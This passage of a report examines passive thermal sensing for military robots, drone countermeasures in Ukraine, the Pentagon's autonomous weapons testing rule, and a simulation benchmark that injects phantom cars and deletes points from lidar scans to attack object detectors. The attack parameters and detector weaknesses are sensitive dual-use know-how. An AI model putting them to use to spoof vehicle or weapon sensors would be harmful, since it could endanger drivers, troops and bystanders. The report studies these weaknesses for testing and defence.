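*Passive sensing* avoids the problem because it emits nothing. DARPA set out to make it work in complete darkness with the Invisible Headlights programme. In the February 2020 announcement, *Invisible Headlights*, programme manager Joe Altepeter ruled out radar and visible light as well as lasers. The teams were to build a three-dimensional picture using only the infrared light that every object gives off because of its temperature.

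DARPA planned 57 months of work in three phases. The teams would spend 18 months finding out whether natural heat contains enough information to drive by, 21 months designing and testing sensors, and 18 months building prototypes that could compete with lidar and other active sensors. One group of teams would adapt existing thermal cameras for speeds up to 25 mph (40 km/h), and another would invent sensors for higher speeds.

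The speeds are demanding because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. By DARPA's figures, a vehicle has to see 20 m ahead at 40 km/h, 80 m at 80 km/h and 320 m at 160 km/h. The number of points it needs per update also rises, from about 100,000 at the lowest of these speeds to 25 million at the highest. But DARPA did not require the teams to calculate the picture in real time or to write driving software, so a team could meet the targets without a self-driving vehicle.

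DARPA (2021) named four teams. The companies Areté Associates and Kitware worked mainly on algorithms and on cameras that record many infrared wavelengths. A team led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and another at Purdue University worked on new detectors. An Army laboratory recorded heat images and matching lidar scans for all four teams.

Two cameras side by side can measure distance by triangulation, but they need features that both can recognise. Thermal images often lack them, because every object also reflects the glow of its neighbours and the detail washes out. The best-documented result of the programme uses the air instead. Water vapour absorbs some infrared wavelengths more than others, so heat that has crossed more air carries a deeper imprint of it. Dorken Gallastegi, Rueda-Chacón and colleagues (2023), in *Absorption-Based, Passive Range Imaging from Hyperspectral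 Thermal Measurements*, model the light at one wavelength as

observed = t^d × object + (1 − t^d) × air

Here t is the share of light that gets through one metre of air, d is the distance, and "object" and "air" are the heat that each gives off. The equation leaves out reflected light. Subtracting the air's heat from both sides gives

observed − air = t^d × (object − air)

Suppose the air transmits 99.5% of light per metre at one wavelength and nearly all of it at a neighbouring one. If the object's brightness differs from the air's by the same amount at both wavelengths, the difference measured at the first is 78% of that at the second from 50 m away, and 61% from 100 m. The ratio of the two measured differences therefore gives the distance.

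The method's main weakness is that it cannot measure the distance to an object as warm as the air, because the right-hand side of the second equation is then zero at any distance. In a simulation of a rock 100 m away, a version using 256 wavelengths had a typical error of 2.4 m when the rock was 8 degrees cooler than the air and 10.1 m when it was 2 degrees cooler. With only two wavelengths, the errors were 6.5 m and 27.2 m.

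The team then applied the method to a real scene of grass and trees recorded around sunset. It recovered features between 15 and 150 m away, and the distances broadly matched a lidar scan. Shiny surfaces caused the largest errors because they reflect heat from the sky, which has passed through a lot of air and so makes the surface seem far away. The team found these places by looking for the imprint of ozone, which is scarce near the ground, and discarded 7% of the picture. The data came from clear air, so the method has no demonstrated advantage in smoke. Dorken Gallastegi and colleagues note that dense fog or dust might require a model that includes scattering.

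*Absorption-Feature-Guided Distance-Decoupled Estimation and Band Selection for LWIR Hyperspectral Passive Ranging* (Liu, Fan and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology, 2026) improves on this with the same public recordings. The new method measured a patch of grass at an average of 35.45 m and a tree at 56.11 m, where the lidar gave 35.25 m and 57.48 m respectively. The earlier group's code gave 39.73 m and 83.67 m for the same patches. The new method took 77 seconds per scene on a modest computer, compared with 168 minutes for the older code.

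The averages look better than the individual measurements, which scattered around the average by about 3.4 m within the grass patch and about 10 m in the tree. Some of this scatter is real, since neither surface is perfectly flat, but DARPA's example targets included an accuracy of 1% of the distance, which is 35 cm at 35 m. In 77 seconds, a vehicle at 40 km/h covers more than 850 m.

Other work using the programme's data does not need exact distances. Yellin and colleagues (2024), in *Concurrent Band Selection and Traversability Estimation From Long Wave Hyperspectral Imagery*, trained a neural network to mark drivable ground in heat images of forest, desert, snow and ponds. The network also learned which few wavelengths it needed, which would allow a simpler camera. *Universal computational thermal imaging overcoming the ghosting effect* (2026) presents a method that restores surface texture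 to washed-out thermal images by day and night. Unlike HADAR, an earlier method, it does not need a library of known materials. Sharper texture should make it easier to match features between paired cameras.

DARPA now lists Invisible Headlights as complete, but has given no end date or results from the planned contest against active sensors. The programme's most lasting public product may be its data. According to Kitware's *DARPA Invisible Headlights Dataset*, the collection covers about 145 routes at four American sites, with lidar scans as the reference. The published studies analyse recorded images, and none reports a vehicle driving by these methods. They show that heat can reveal distance in favourable scenes, but not whether a robot could use it quickly enough to steer.

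### Driving with paired cameras

Engineers had already driven vehicles at night with two ordinary thermal cameras. Lee, Rankin and colleagues, in *LWIR passive perception system for stealthy unmanned ground vehicle night operations*, describe a system that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory built for the US Navy's research office. The aim was to resupply Marines over rough ground without a driver and without a light that the enemy could see. The cameras sat 0.75 m apart and measured distance by comparing where an object appeared in the two pictures, with an expected error of

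error = z² × Δp ÷ (f × B)

where z is the distance, Δp the error in matching the pictures, f the focal length (both in pixels) and B the gap between the cameras. For this system, that comes to 0.35 m at 20 m. The error grows with the square of the distance, so it would be 1.4 m at 40 m and almost 9 m at 100 m.

Lee and colleagues therefore limited the speed to 5 metres a second (18 km/h), at which the vehicle could stop on level gravel within about 7 m. An hour after sunset, they tested it on a course of buildings, dirt roads, vegetation and barrels at a Marine base in California. The cameras detected the barrels at 15 to 18 m. The vehicle completed 8 of 17 segments without help. The safety driver stopped it in 7, and in the other 2 it found no path and stayed put.

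The cameras' narrow field of view caused most of the safety stops. They covered 45 degrees, of which 33 gave usable distances, so the vehicle missed barriers on either side in tight corners and corridors. A spinning lidar covers all directions and would have avoided this problem. The team's suggestions included a wider lens or a camera that turns, but the vehicle they tested, though stealthy, was far from dependable.

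Southwest Research Institute (SwRI), a research organisation in Texas, took the same approach with ordinary cameras. Its system, VORA, uses a neural network to compare the pictures from a stereo camera and combines them with data from motion sensors to track the vehicle's position and map the ground. Towler, Garza and Chambers (2025), in *VORA*, justify the choice on grounds of stealth, "since lidars can alert observers", and cost. They tested the system on a vehicle off-road, but their summary gives no speed or distance to compare with the thermal system's.

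In Vision Systems Design's *SwRI Develops Off-Road Autonomous System with Passive Sensors* (2024), SwRI's Garza acknowledges that the camera-based system does not overcome the difficulties cameras have in bad weather, in poor visibility or with hidden objects. The article also says lidar works in any weather, which the fog and smoke tests contradict.

Computing power used to be another obstacle. In 2019, Hecla considered distance measurement from video barely practical in real time, because a laptop needed 10 to 30 minutes to reconstruct one square metre from 30 photographs. A fixed pair of cameras makes the calculation much easier, and both the JPL and SwRI systems ran it while driving.

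Darkness is harder to overcome with ordinary cameras. *AsterNav* (2026) describes a small drone that flies in total darkness with a single camera, but the drone needs a low-power light that projects a pattern onto its surroundings. It therefore still emits light, which passive sensing was meant to avoid, though at lower power than a floodlight.

### Exchanging one set of countermeasures for another

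The table compares the options for a ground robot. The entries for smoke refer to ordinary smoke that blocks visible light.

| Sensor | Can the enemy detect it? | Smoke | Darkness | Distance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | yes, with night-vision or short-wave infrared equipment | fails in dense smoke | works | a few centimetres |
| Lidar used only when needed | only during a scan | fails in dense smoke | works | a few centimetres, with gaps between scans |
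| Radar | yes, with a radio receiver | works | works | good in distance, but a coarse picture |
| Paired ordinary cameras | no emission | fail in dense smoke | fail without added light | good nearby, poor far away |
| Paired thermal cameras | no emission | often work | work if temperatures differ | about 0.35 m at 20 m in JPL's system |

The trials with ground robots showed that radar is the obvious sensor to pair with lidar in smoke. The National Academies explain that lidar gives a sharper picture than radar because its wavelength is shorter, and that both have an advantage over passive sensors because they control their own illumination. But an enemy can detect a robot by either kind of illumination, so radar does not solve the problem of stealth.

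A robot without lidar is immune to some of the attacks that work on lidar. An enemy cannot inject false pulses into a camera, because cameras don't time pulses, and cloth that absorbs infrared light at 905 nanometres is plainly visible to a daylight camera. But a laser can dazzle the camera, smoke and darkness can blind it, and a mirror produces the same false car in its images as in lidar data.

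Thermal cameras are the hardest passive sensors to blind because they resist ordinary smoke and near-infrared lasers. However, the smoke that the US Army was seeking in 2026 is supposed to block them too. They can also lose contrast around dawn and dusk, when the ground and the objects on it may reach the same temperature.

Some surfaces also mislead these systems. Before Liu and colleagues corrected for reflected sky, their method estimated the distance to a shiny test board as 181 m, while lidar measured 31 m. With the correction, the estimate was 30 m. In the JPL tests, the repeated pattern on a shipping container made the cameras place a false wall behind the real one, until the team added a filter that compares the pictures at two resolutions. Nobody in these studies used either effect as an attack. A defender could try to cause such errors with sheet metal or a striped wall, but the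 two corrections suggest that software could reduce them.

Leaving out the lidar also does not hide the robot completely. An engine is warm, tyres and tracks make noise, and a remote operator needs a radio link. Leaving it out improves concealment most for an electric robot that drives itself at night, and least for a diesel truck in a convoy.

Switching the lidar on only when the robot needs it might keep much of the benefit. A robot that takes a tenth-of-a-second scan every two seconds emits light 5% of the time. A camera that records continuously could still catch the flashes, but a soldier searching with goggles might miss them, and a laser operator would lose the signal needed for tracking. At 5 metres a second, the robot would drive 10 m between scans, relying on its cameras. JPL's thermal cameras were part of a system that also carried lidar and daylight cameras, so it had the necessary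 hardware, but Lee and colleagues report no test of this kind. Intermittent scanning also wouldn't help much in smoke, where the cameras fail and the robot most needs its lidar.

### What armies and suppliers choose

The US Army has paid for both approaches. *Scout AI embedded autonomy supplier*, by the investment research firm Sacra, reports that in August 2025 the Army made an award to Scout AI, Forterra and Overland AI to fit their software to its light infantry vehicles, which soldiers were to try in May 2026.

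Scout AI uses only cameras. ASDNews' *Scout AI Awarded Army UxS Autonomy Contract* (2025) describes its system, Fury, as a single trained model that drives from camera images, with cheap hardware that is hard to detect. On its website, Scout AI says it omits lidar and radar for stealth, simplicity and lower power use, and that one daylight or thermal camera is enough. These are the supplier's claims, without test figures. A single camera cannot triangulate distance from one picture, so the model has to infer it from movement and from what it has learned about the sizes of objects.

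Overland AI still uses lidar. According to OODA Loop, its software combines lidar with stereo cameras to cross difficult ground at useful speeds without GPS or a radio link. Military Aerospace's *Overland AI demonstrates autonomous maneuver and battlefield networking in joint military exercise* reports, based on the company's account, that its vehicles crossed berms and got past anti-vehicle ditches and minefields in Morocco. Ditches are a good reason to keep a precise sensor, because a stereo camera pair whose distance estimate is off by a metre or more at 40 m may not detect the far edge in time.

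Interest in sensing without emissions extends beyond robots. TechRadar's *UK passive radar hunts drones without transmitting a single signal* reports that BAE Systems has developed a radar that detects aircraft and drones using existing television and radio broadcasts, so it can watch the sky without giving away its position. The radar, which does not guide vehicles, is due for trials in 2027.

Suppliers still choose lidar for mapping. Teledyne FLIR certified Hovermap for places where unmanned systems can lose GPS, as James (2026) explains in *Teledyne FLIR & Emesent Expand Integration of LiDAR Payloads for Unmanned Systems*. An enemy has to be inside the same tunnel or building to see most of the light, and a map with errors of several metres would be of little use to the soldiers who follow.

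## Opponents who adapt: drones in Ukraine and the US testing rule

A robot that steers by camera avoids the laser attacks that work on lidar, but an enemy can attack the camera instead. An *adaptive adversary* is an opponent who learns how a system or its defence works and changes tactics to beat it. Few of the lidar experiments included one. In most, a team chose one type of smoke, mirror or laser and measured its effect. The war in Ukraine is the best-documented case of two sides adapting to each other for years. It is good evidence of how quickly opponents find countermeasures, but because its drones fly mostly by camera and radio, it is poor evidence about lidar.

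### How drones got past the jammers

In the first year after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, both armies relied on commercial quadcopters controlled by radio on a standard frequency. A jammer that filled this frequency with noise cut the pilot off. Meduza's July 2026 overview, *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine*, reports that within months of the first jamming, operators of the Mavic, a quadcopter from the Chinese maker DJI, received new software that let them change frequency. A jammer then has to cover every frequency the drone might use. A jammer that can block one channel out to 1 km can block ten channels only out to about 320 m with the same total power, because received power falls with the square of the distance.

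Drone makers also tried to depend less on the radio link. Russia and Ukraine had begun work on machine vision for the last stretch of the flight by mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Russia introduced it on the Lancet-3 loitering munition later that year, and Ukraine demonstrated its own version in March 2024.

Machine vision worked unevenly. In footage published in January 2024, a Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, turned aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. None of the published footage showed a Lancet-3 going after a camouflaged target. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years said in May 2025 that the cameras on small drones could not recognise a target 500 m away and the drones had trouble following moving targets.

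From mid-2024 Russian forces therefore turned to a simpler method, which armies had used in wire-guided missiles for decades. The drone unrolls an optical fibre behind it, which carries the picture to the pilot and the pilot's commands back. There is no radio signal to jam, and the pilot recognises the target, so there is no weak software to fool. A year later Ukraine was still trying to catch up in production. The method has since spread to the Middle East, where fibre-optic drones attacked Israeli armoured vehicles in Lebanon, as Meduza reports.

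Soldiers who can't jam a drone have to hide from it, block it or shoot it down. Both armies have hung nets over supply roads, welded cages onto vehicles and set out dummy equipment. A net catches a fibre-optic drone as well as a radio-controlled one. Russian ground robots were laying smoke against Ukrainian drone pilots by January 2026. Ukraine had begun to field interceptor drones with onboard AI by mid-2025. Russia developed one called Yolka, which carries no warhead and destroys drones by ramming them. It homes in by camera and reportedly does worse when launched towards the sun.

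| Date | Change | What it answered | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| within months of the first jamming | pilots change radio frequency | jammers on one fixed frequency | jammers that cover more frequencies |
| mid-2023 to March 2024 | machine vision guides the last stretch | loss of the radio link | clutter, camouflage, distant or moving targets |
| from mid-2024 | control through an optical fibre | jamming and weak recognition software | needs a pilot for the whole flight |
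| by mid-2025 | interceptor drones with onboard AI | drones that jamming cannot stop | short range, poor view in some light |
| January 2026 | ground robots lay smoke | pilots who aim by video | wind, and thermal cameras |

These steps came a few months to a year apart. Russia answered jamming with partial autonomy, then went back to human pilots controlling drones by cable when the software proved unreliable.

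Lidar barely appears in these reports. The Institute for the Study of War describes a Russian drone with a laser rangefinder, which measures distance in only one direction and produces no point cloud, and one Ukrainian mother drone uses lidar to measure distances. Neither Meduza nor the institute mentions a case in which smoke, a mirror or a laser defeated a lidar at the front. With so few lidars there, neither army has had much reason to try, so the lack of reported cases doesn't show that lidar would withstand these countermeasures.

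### How much the drones decide for themselves

Assessments of the autonomy in use differ partly because people apply the word to two kinds of weapon. The Pentagon calls a weapon *autonomous* if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and *semi-autonomous* if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected. A drone that keeps flying at a vehicle the pilot selected is semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its software.

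Sceptics have good evidence that nearly all strikes are still of this kind. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither side had used drones with full AI at scale. A year later, Meduza stated in an overview that every drone still needed at least one human operator. Cheap attack drones usually can't search for targets on their own because their cameras are too crude and their flights too short, so separate reconnaissance drones find the targets.

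The institute's own paper contains the strongest evidence on the other side. A Ukrainian electronic warfare expert described Russian drones that fly in groups of two to six, navigate by the look of the terrain, and reportedly find, classify and select targets without an operator approving the strike. Russian forces were said to be launching 30 to 50 a day in tests. Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in the same month that the mother drone could by itself find and strike targets up to 300 km away, using two attack drones. The Ukrainian news site Glavcom, citing The Washington Post, reported that by September 2026 both sides were relying increasingly on autonomous targeting.

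Meduza's flat statement contradicts the report about the Russian drones. Most likely, drones that choose their own targets exist in small but growing numbers, mostly in trials. Neither army publishes the share of its strikes in which software chose the target.

American policy is moving in the same direction. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a targeting doctrine which states that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not currently select or strike targets by itself. However, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons could operate fully autonomously but serve as semi-autonomous ones only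 because of policy.

### The Pentagon's testing rule

The Pentagon first issued a directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The new version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires testing that gives enough confidence that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons will work in "realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Its definition of failure includes jamming, spoofing and decoys, as well as software errors and human mistakes. Developers also have to make any AI in the weapon resilient against "adversarial attacks and spoofing".

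In addition to testing, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before soldiers receive it. Exceptions include operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so Oshkosh's driverless cargo trucks and the robots that map tunnels can enter service without meeting this test. They still have to go through ordinary equipment trials. Most of the evidence on lidar countermeasures concerns unarmed machines like these. An armed robot that steers by lidar would probably fall under the directive, and a munition that picks its targets by lidar, as LOCAAS did, certainly would.

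The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update should also treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Weapon reviews would then cover false lidar returns even if the sensor were on an unarmed scout and the missile were launched from elsewhere.

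The deadline passed on 3 September. Officials were still revising the text that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian article that also relays Washington Post reporting. No new version appears to be public as of early December 2026, so the 2023 text still stands. The memorandum calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and defines robustness to include conditions outside those the designers intended, but it also orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

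Congress may write the testing requirement into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill repeats the requirement about adaptive adversaries and puts the Pentagon's operational test office in charge of enforcing it. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

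### What a lidar-guided weapon would have to show

The requirement fits in one sentence, but for a weapon that depends on lidar it amounts to a long list of tests.

The testers would need attackers who know the sensor. For example, fingerprinted lidars withstood the stream of false pulses that Sato and colleagues tried in 2023, but not the version the team adapted to them two years later. Bouferroum and colleagues ran a small test of this type when they made their phantoms brighter, as an attacker who knew how MirrorGuard worked would.

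Informed attackers also change how to read a failure rate. Suppose a weapon fails in 2% of attacks with each of four countermeasures and in 60% of attacks with a fifth. If opponents try all five equally often, the failure rate is the average:

(2% + 2% + 2% + 2% + 60%) ÷ 5 = 13.6%

An opponent who has found the weak point uses the fifth countermeasure every time, so the failure rate is 60%. A report that gives only the average omits this rate, which is the one that matters in a war.

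Countermeasures also have to be tested in combination. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon fails less than once in a hundred attempts, testers need about 300 runs in a row without a failure. Smoke, mirrors, dark cloth, lasers and decoys make ten possible pairs, so testing every pair would take about 3,000 runs in a single set of weather and terrain conditions. LOCAAS has no more than ten published free flights.

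Smoke with a radar phantom matters more than some other pairs because it attacks both the lidar and its usual fallback. The combined effect of smoke and a laser is harder to predict. A cloud with a transmittance of 10% makes the false pulses ten times stronger relative to the real returns, because the attacker's light crosses the cloud once and the lidar's own light crosses it twice. But the smoke also makes it harder for the attacker to find the lidar and keep the beam on it.

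The directive also requires a weapon that can't carry out an attack within the commander's limits to break off or get further input from an operator. A ground robot can stop and wait, but an enemy then knows that a smoke grenade will halt it. A munition in the air can't stop, and if an enemy jams its radio, it can't reach its operator either. A weapon that broke off at every doubtful scan would be safe but useless, so the Pentagon asks for an acceptable level of unintended attacks while the weapon still does its job, rather than the lowest possible level.

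A weapon can break off an attack only if it detects that something is wrong. Smoke gives plenty of signs, but a good decoy or a mirror gives hardly any. The rule therefore protects much better against missing lidar returns than against false ones.

An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its software, targets, surroundings or "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ substantially from those approved. Developers must also retest changes to the software and confirm that they can quickly reprogram it with new data. In Ukraine, new tactics appeared every few months to a year, so under a strict reading of the rule, three senior officials would have to review a weapon again about as often. Under a looser reading, the first approval could cover a wide range of countermeasures and avoid such frequent reviews.

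Retesting also depends on someone monitoring the weapon after delivery, and this may be where the process is weakest. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, which the US Government Accountability Office published in October 2026. Six had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system in service. The survey covered ten of more than 300 projects and measured them against a 2021 memo on responsible AI, not against the directive, so it doesn't show that any weapon breaks the rule.

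### ATLAS: nine detectors under simulated attack

The directive favours automated tools, including simulation, for retesting whenever they are feasible. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) describes a civilian example of such a tool for lidar. The Georgia Tech team took 195 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each from the public dataset of the robotaxi company Waymo and altered the lidar scans in twelve ways. They then tested nine published object-detection programs on the resulting scans, which numbered more than 460,000.

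Six of the twelve versions add a phantom car 15 to 20 m ahead. The team copied the phantom's points from real cars in the recordings, removed any that a nearer object would block, and varied the number of points from 100 to 1,000. In three versions the phantom keeps a constant distance from the car, and in the other three it stands still in the road while the car approaches. The other six versions hide a real vehicle by deleting points from a slice of the scan 10 to 60 degrees wide. The share of points deleted, 90% to 100%, comes from road and stationary tests by Sato and colleagues in 2025. Attacks alternate with normal driving every 32 scans, or 3.2 seconds.

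The table gives results for five of the nine detectors. The accuracy column shows the standard score on unaltered data, out of 100. The phantom is the densest version standing still in the road.

| Detector | What it uses | Accuracy | Phantom accepted | Vehicle hidden, 20° slice | Vehicle hidden, 60° slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | one scan | 65.7 | 32% | 100% | 77% |
| PHiM | one scan, in sectors | 68.7 | 33% | 99% | 74% |
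| LoGoNet | one scan and cameras | 68.6 | 37% | 100% | 68% |
| MSF-8f | eight scans | 74.4 | 54% | 99% | 54% |
| PTT | one scan and 32 scans' earlier detections | 74.9 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

Across all versions, the detectors accepted between 7% and 54% of the phantoms and missed between 50% and 100% of the hidden vehicles. Detectors that were more accurate on ordinary data coped better with deleted points but accepted phantoms more easily. Zhang and colleagues ranked the nine detectors by resistance to each kind of attack, and the two rankings were nearly opposite. An army that replaced CenterPoint with MSF-8f would gain nearly nine points of accuracy, but its vehicles would accept about two thirds more of these phantoms. Retesting on ordinary data would show the gain in accuracy but not the greater vulnerability to phantoms.

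The attack hid fewer vehicles in a wider slice because it deletes only about 90% of the points there. A car that normally returns 500 points keeps 50, which is often enough for the better detectors to find it. When the attack deletes every point, as in the 20-degree slice, no detector does well.

Memory of earlier scans helped less than one might expect. One detector that combines four scans missed about 47% of the hidden vehicles when only the newest scan was altered and about 90% when all four were. After one clean scan arrived, it missed about 15%, although the other three scans still lacked the vehicles. These programs therefore rely most on the newest scan, which speeds up recovery but gives little protection when a car they have already detected suddenly vanishes.

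Zhang and colleagues blame the weakness to phantoms on a common training technique, in which developers copy cars from one recorded scene and paste them into others to create more examples. Pasted cars look much like injected ones, so the program learns to accept both. The evidence is indirect. The team added a memory module to PHiM that compares each scan with a prediction. The module slightly reduced the share of hidden vehicles, from 87% to 82% with the widest slice, but it increased the share of accepted phantoms in five of six versions. Training the same detector with and without pasted cars would have been a more direct test, but the team does not report one.

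LoGoNet, the detector that also used cameras, was no safer. It accepted up to 37% of phantoms that were absent from the camera images, because it uses the images to enrich the lidar data and does not check one against the other. This result comes from one program, so it is weak evidence about fusion that requires both sensors to agree.

### What the simulation leaves out

ATLAS compares detectors well because all nine faced the same attacks. Its figures are less reliable as estimates of danger on a road, and they can be too high or too low.

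- **Too pessimistic about phantoms on new lidars.** The simulated points land where the attacker wants them, which random pulse timing prevents, so these results apply best to older lidars without it.
- **Strict scoring.** A detection counts only if its box overlaps the true one by at least 70%. A vehicle that the software reports slightly out of place counts as hidden, though a car would still brake for it. A phantom reported slightly out of place counts as rejected, though the car might brake for that too.
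- **No driving.** The recordings continue whatever the detector reports, so no result shows whether a vehicle would have stopped or crashed.
- **No adapting attacker.** The schedule of attacks is fixed, and nobody searched for the moment or position that would hurt a given detector most.

Zhang and colleagues write that tests with real attacking hardware are still necessary. Their benchmark has larger gaps for military use. The scenes are American streets, the targets are civilian vehicles, and none of the versions includes smoke, mirrors, decoys or a radar to check the lidar against. The benchmark also covers detection but not localization.

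The method would still suit an army as a quick check after a software update. Engineers could keep a library of recorded and simulated attacks and run every new version against it overnight. This can catch an update that reopens an old weakness, but the developers know the attacks in advance, and a fixed library can't reveal a weakness that an enemy discovers next month.

### Do cheap countermeasures hold autonomous weapons back?

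If a few mirrors can stop a car and a pile of debris can draw a loitering munition, cheap countermeasures may act as a brake on autonomous weapons. The best evidence for this from Ukraine is about cost. Meduza concludes that jamming alone can't win the contest, but that the need to get round it makes drones much more expensive to produce. The relation is simple:

cost per hit = price of one weapon ÷ share that hit

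The cost of each hit doubles if a countermeasure halves a drone's hit rate or if an improvement doubles the drone's price. This cost matters to the Pentagon, whose planned Autonomous Warfare Command, due to start work by October 2027, has "winning the cost exchange" in its approved mission (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

A higher cost per hit is rarely enough to stop the use of a cheap weapon, though. If a $500 drone hits one time in five, each hit costs $2,500. A countermeasure that halves the hit rate raises that to $5,000, still a small fraction of the price of an armoured vehicle. The added cost is a stronger deterrent to using an expensive weapon that carries one sensor and hunts one target, which describes LOCAAS better than a strike drone.

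The countermeasures that have lasted in Ukraine depend least on the enemy's sensor. Drones carry small warheads, so troops in fortifications and cellars can still hold out against them, and software updates don't change that. Neither army has managed to wipe out the other's drone operators over a wide area. Countermeasures aimed at one link or one sensor lose effectiveness much sooner. A fixed-frequency jammer became much less useful within months, and lidar fingerprinting resisted known removal attacks for about two years.

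Because jamming disrupted human control, it also gave both sides a reason to hand the last part of the attack to software. This counts against the idea that countermeasures act as a brake on autonomy. Fibre-optic control has relieved that pressure for now, but the pressure will return if an army finds a good way to cut or trace the fibres.

Countermeasures may also make autonomous weapons more dangerous to people who are not their targets. Someone who blinds or deceives a weapon usually wants it to miss but can't choose what it does instead. The Lancet that swerved hit debris but could have hit a house. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* adds that software may find and attack targets much faster than people can react, which leaves less time to step in after a misidentification or bad data. Spoofers supply bad data on purpose. With most detectors in ATLAS,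 at least a fifth of the accepted phantoms had confidence scores above 0.7, so a rule that sends only doubtful cases to an operator would let many of them through.

An army can add to the risk when it adapts its own weapon, for example if engineers loosen the matching rule to catch disguised launchers. Friendly troops are also at risk. An army's jammers disturb its own drones, and the Russian group drones recognise each other by differently coloured wings, which smoke or mud can hide.

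International rules offer little protection against this so far. According to UNN, American and Russian delegates at UN talks in Geneva in September 2026 had the words "predictably" and "reliably" removed from a draft on autonomous weapons, along with a requirement that a person verify targets chosen by AI. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch, quoted by Adevărul, expects weaker rules to lead to more harm to civilians. With weaker international rules, the test in Directive 3000.09 would matter more for American weapons, because it is one of the few written rules that cover how a weapon behaves when an enemy interferes with it.

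There is solid evidence that countermeasures are temporary, at least those aimed at one sensor or radio link. The evidence that they endanger bystanders is limited to one filmed swerve, a simulation on civilian data and a plausible argument, because armies do not publish what their homing weapons hit by mistake. The Senate committee's draft would make the Pentagon record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such a record could settle much of the dispute if outsiders could read it, but Liang wrote in summer 2026 that the draft's path through Congress was uncertain.
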